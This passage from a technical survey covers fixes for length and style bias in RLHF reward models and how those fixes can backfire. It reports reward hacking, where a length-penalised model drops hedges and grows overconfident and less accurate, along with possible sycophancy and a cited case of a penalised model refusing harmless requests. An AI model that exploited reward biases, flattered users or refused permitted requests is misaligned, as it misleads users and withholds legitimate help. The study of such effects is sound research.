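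Wang and colleagues weighted each Skywork pair by estimating how counting it more heavily would change the reward model's errors on RM-Bench. Retraining with these weights raised the score on Hard by 14 points but lowered the score on Easy by the same amount. The retrained model was also much worse at judging answers to prompts that sound sensitive but should be answered. Because each pair had its own weight, the researchers could trace most of this damage to a small class of training pairs.

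They then set separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt. Accuracy rose by 10.2 points on Hard and fell by 5.6 on Easy, a better trade-off. But accuracy on RewardBench 2, another test of reward models, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 under the first set of weights. RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, because the researchers had used RM-Bench to calculate the weights.

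### Separating length from quality

ODIN, a design from 2024, gives the reward model two output layers. Training pushes one to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and the developer uses only the second to train the language model. But ordinary correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, so if scores rise with length up to a point and then fall, the correlation can be zero even though length still affects the scores.

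Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore fitted the curve first. They trained an ordinary reward model, then trained a small second model to predict its scores from length alone. The scores rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, sometimes falling slightly. In the last stage they trained the reward model further with the loss

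$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \big|\,\text{corr}(r, \hat r)\,\big|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\hat r$ is the score predicted from length. The second term penalises any correlation between $r$ and $\hat r$. The researchers updated the two models in turn, eight steps at a time, so that the curve stayed fitted to the changing scores.

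They called the result FiMi-RM and compared it with three alternatives on Anthropic's preference data. Each reward model relabelled 8,000 pairs, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on those labels with DPO. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the SFT model's.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen answer is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
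|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 61.7% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 62.9% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63.2% | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 62.2% | 174 |

FiMi-RM had the lowest overall accuracy of the four models compared, at 69.8 per cent against 70.1 for the ordinary model, yet the language model trained with it gave answers about a third shorter and won more often. The benefit was smaller with Google's Gemma 2 9B, whose length-controlled win rate rose from 57.4 to 59.5 per cent.

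Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero correlation between score and length may be the wrong target. People often prefer a detailed answer for its content, and sometimes ask for one, so a reward model without that correlation would undervalue useful detail.

### Correcting several style biases at once

Two methods from 2026 alter a finished reward model without retraining it, and both correct other biases as well as length. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold type. Their method, CIRM, fixes these neurons at their median values when the reward model scores an answer, so their activity no longer varies with the answer. It alters fewer than 2 per cent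 of the neurons.

Applying CIRM to the FsfairX reward model changed little. Llama 3 8B, trained with DPO on labels from the altered reward model, won 51.2 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons, up from 49.7 per cent with the unaltered one. CIRM may have improved the answers, but it shortened them only from 2,368 to 2,345 characters.

By contrast, a plain length penalty on the rewards, used with another reward model, cut Llama's answers from 2,193 to 1,571 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5 to 44.5 per cent, while the ordinary win rate fell from 47.5 to 40.2 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much of the lost text was useful, which neither win rate measures.

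BiasReducer, the method Liu and colleagues propose, changes only the reward model's final layer. That layer holds a list of weights, $w$, and multiplies them by the numbers that represent an answer inside the model. The researchers find a direction $c$ in those numbers that goes with an attribute such as length, confidence or sycophancy, and subtract part of the weights along it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot c}{c \cdot c}\,c$$

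With $\lambda = 1$, moving an answer along $c$ no longer changes its score. The $\lambda$ chosen for each attribute is the one that changes scores most without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than a set amount. For a new set of answers, the method identifies the attributes that most affect the scores and corrects for them, without needing labels for which answers people preferred.

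Correcting several attributes raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons from 52.5 to 60.8 per cent. On Arena votes where the voter rejected the answer with the advantage in style, agreement with the voter rose from about 33 to 51 per cent. But in both tests the better answer has the style that reward models tend to undervalue, so a reward model that merely penalised the opposite style would also improve.

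Shinoda and colleagues also tested a correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. The table shows RM-Bench accuracy for FsfairX.

| Version of FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Fitted curve subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

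Subtracting the curve raised accuracy on Hard by 30 points and lowered it on Easy by 29. The corrected model favoured the plainer answer and was slightly less accurate when the styles matched.

The better evidence for BiasReducer comes from language models trained with an edited reward model. Liu and colleagues report that these models were less wordy and less sycophantic, and that their answers were of comparable quality. This result still depends on an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which assessed wordiness, sycophancy and quality.

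### Charging for length during training

Park and colleagues built a length penalty into DPO. They subtracted $\alpha$ points per token from the reward and repeated the derivation of DPO, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

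$y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. Only the last term is new. At the start of training the two logarithms are zero, so ordinary DPO learns equally from every pair. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a chosen answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the new term is 1. The loss then assigns the rater's choice a 73 per cent probability based on length alone, and the model learns less from the pair than it would under ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is instead 100 tokens shorter, that probability is 27 per cent, and the model learns 2.7 times as strongly as from the first pair.

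The penalty brought answers much closer to the SFT model's length. With GPT-4 as the judge, it slightly raised the win rate on Anthropic's dialogues at a given $\beta$ and slightly lowered it on Reddit summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The gain was clearer when answers were equally long. Ordinary DPO can also shorten answers if $\beta$ is large enough to keep the model close to its starting point, but the length penalty achieved the same length with win rates about 15 to 20 per cent higher.

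A strong penalty made the implicit reward fall with length on answers from the training data, but the reward still rose with length on answers the trained models wrote themselves, whatever the penalty. Checking only the training data would have missed this rise, though part of it may come from adding up a score over more tokens.

A fixed charge per token has another weakness: a model can earn reward by being brief even when its answer is bad. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a length penalty made answers shrink quickly and task performance suffer at every strength they tried. Their method, GR3, divides the reward instead:

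$$\hat R(x,y) = \frac{R(x,y)}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

$R$ is the original reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\ell$ is the answer's length, and $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the model's answers to the same prompt. At the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75 per cent of its reward, one half as long keeps 86 per cent, and one twice as long keeps 60 per cent. Halving an average-length answer adds about 0.10 to the reward if the answer is good ($R = 0.9$) but only 0.01 if it is poor ($R = 0.1$). Because each answer is compared only with others to the same prompt, the model isn't penalised when a question needs a long answer.

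| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| After ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| After GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| After ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| After GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

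The larger model gained 15.6 points on Arena-Hard-Auto with seven extra tokens per answer, though both tests rely on LLM judges.

Li and colleagues set the penalty's strength, $\alpha$, to the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length still almost always earned more than its group's average. At $\alpha = 1$, answers became much shorter but were little better than the starting model's. The method also doesn't fully protect quality. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so if all the answers to a prompt are equally poor, only length separates their rewards, and the model just learns to be brief.

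### Changing the finished model

Users can ask for a different style, but how well this works depends on the model. Freeburg's ban on markdown removed nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's em dashes but left most of GPT-4.1's. An instruction also has to accompany every conversation, as OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins does. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has offered developers a setting for low, medium or high verbosity, though it doesn't fix pet phrases or dense sentences. A setting works well for habits that readers disagree about because each reader can choose, whereas preference training tends to give everyone what the majority likes.

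Software can also block listed phrases as the model writes, by setting the probability of certain tokens to zero. Because tokens are often pieces of words, this can block harmless words too. A more precise method lets the whole phrase appear, then returns to its first token and makes the model continue differently. With either method, the model may use a near-synonym instead. A list also works better for fixed phrases such as "rich tapestry" than for patterns such as "not X but Y", whose wording varies.

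Boggia's repair for "not X but Y" is an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The adapter can be tuned so that the model uses the construction as often as people do. This is a better target than zero because human speakers use it often, and a speechwriting model that never used it would also be unlike them. In the Mandarin texts that Peng and colleagues examined, most of the human uses served a purpose.

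The right rate depends on the genre. By Boggia's counts, Claude overused the figure in oratory and underused it in informal answers, so a single setting would make one of them worse. The human rate must also be accurate. If Boggia's detector had the same error rates elsewhere as in the Italian check, a developer who tuned the adapter until the model's count matched the human count would leave the model using the figure nearly five times as often as people do. Even an accurate rate would not show whether the model used the figure where it helped.

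### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when a developer penalises length. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO against the same Skywork reward model that Li and colleagues used, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds. They then gave the trained models trivia questions from TriviaQA, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

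| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |

Calibration error is the typical gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The stronger penalty shortened answers by 17 per cent compared with no penalty. It did not change the multiple-choice score, but trivia accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. The model's confidence also became less useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Training without a penalty caused none of this, so the penalty must be responsible.

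Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for this effect, in which removing one bias from the reward makes the model exploit another. Their explanation starts with hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but", which add tokens. Reward models already give hedged answers lower scores, so a length penalty further increases the reward for dropping the hedge.

That would explain the extra confidence better than it explains the errors. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 of which came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers didn't test whether the trained model relied more on confident wording to get its reward, or whether it declined more questions. The size of the fall is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 29 to 52 per cent. Ordinary GRPO had added only 12 tokens to the average answer,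 so the stronger penalty made answers shorter than they were before training. The milder penalty brought them back to about their original length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were not statistically significant.

The other habit may differ between training runs. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues, who used the same kind of penalty with PPO on three other models. The penalised model still got worse late in training, and the remaining fault was that it tended to refuse harmless requests.

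### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal the problem

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, checking that it still picks the better answer in each pair and that its scores no longer rise with length. But the reward model is then used to train a language model, and what that model learns to write depends on the kinds of answer it was already likely to write.

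Suppose a reward model gives $a$ points for each unit of length, and a repair removes exactly that. In a simple case that Lamparth and colleagues work through, with every feature of the answers following a bell curve, the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives the effect on any other feature $j$:

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{a}{\beta}\,\rho_j$$

$\Delta_j$ is the change in the feature's average in the trained model's answers, measured in standard deviations. $\rho_j$ is the correlation between length and that feature in the *starting* model's answers. If the starting model's longer answers are its more cautious ones, a training run that no longer rewards length will produce more confident answers. If its longer answers are also more often correct, accuracy will fall. With $a/\beta = 1$, four starting models could produce these results from the same repair:

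| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | Success, with a new bias |
| −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, repair and fixed test answers, so the scores on those answers don't differ between rows. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this holds for any test computed from a fixed set of answers, even if the tester knows the true quality of each one. Adding answers or style categories doesn't help, because the test would still lack information about what the language model tends to write.

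Such correlations exist in real models. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other readers. Replies that sided with the person were on average about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, though sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

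Fixed tests still carry some information. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models. Accuracy on a fixed test had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n selection results and 0.61 with PPO results. A developer can use fixed tests to discard bad reward models, but not to confirm that a repair worked.

### Testing what the trained model writes

The test that can detect bias substitution compares answers produced using the original reward model with answers produced using the repaired one. The developer trains a copy of the same language model against each reward model, or uses each to pick the best of many answers, then compares the two sets on true quality and on habits the repair did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a starting model from a different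 family. The judge of quality should use different criteria from the reward model, or it will make the same mistakes.

They applied part of this test to two published length corrections. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to a prompt, with and without each correction. Huang and colleagues' fitted curve reduced the average correlation between score and length across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04, but it often overcorrected among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones compared when choosing the best of 64. One Skywork model's correlation among such answers went from +0.07 to −0.14. The answers it chose after the correction won only 48.2 per cent of length-controlled comparisons with those it had chosen before. On school mathematics, the share of another reward model's choices that were correct fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

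Several of the same researchers had developed the other correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four of them. For the fifth, the corrected choices won only 46.2 per cent of comparisons.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published repairs for biases in preference training. For five, including the two they re-tested, quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve improved quality in the trained or selected answers, but the published results didn't cover other habits that might have changed. The remaining thirteen had no measurement of quality in such answers. None of the 30 came with the evidence needed to rule out bias substitution, or with a measurement of confidence in the answers that training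 or selection produced. Many of the repairs may still have worked as intended.

If the recommended test found no problems, that result would apply only to the habits the developer measured. Measuring length, confidence and sycophancy would not detect the denser grammar that Clark and colleagues produced with a length penalty. To detect it, a developer would also have to count dropped words and stacked nouns, or time people as they read the answers.
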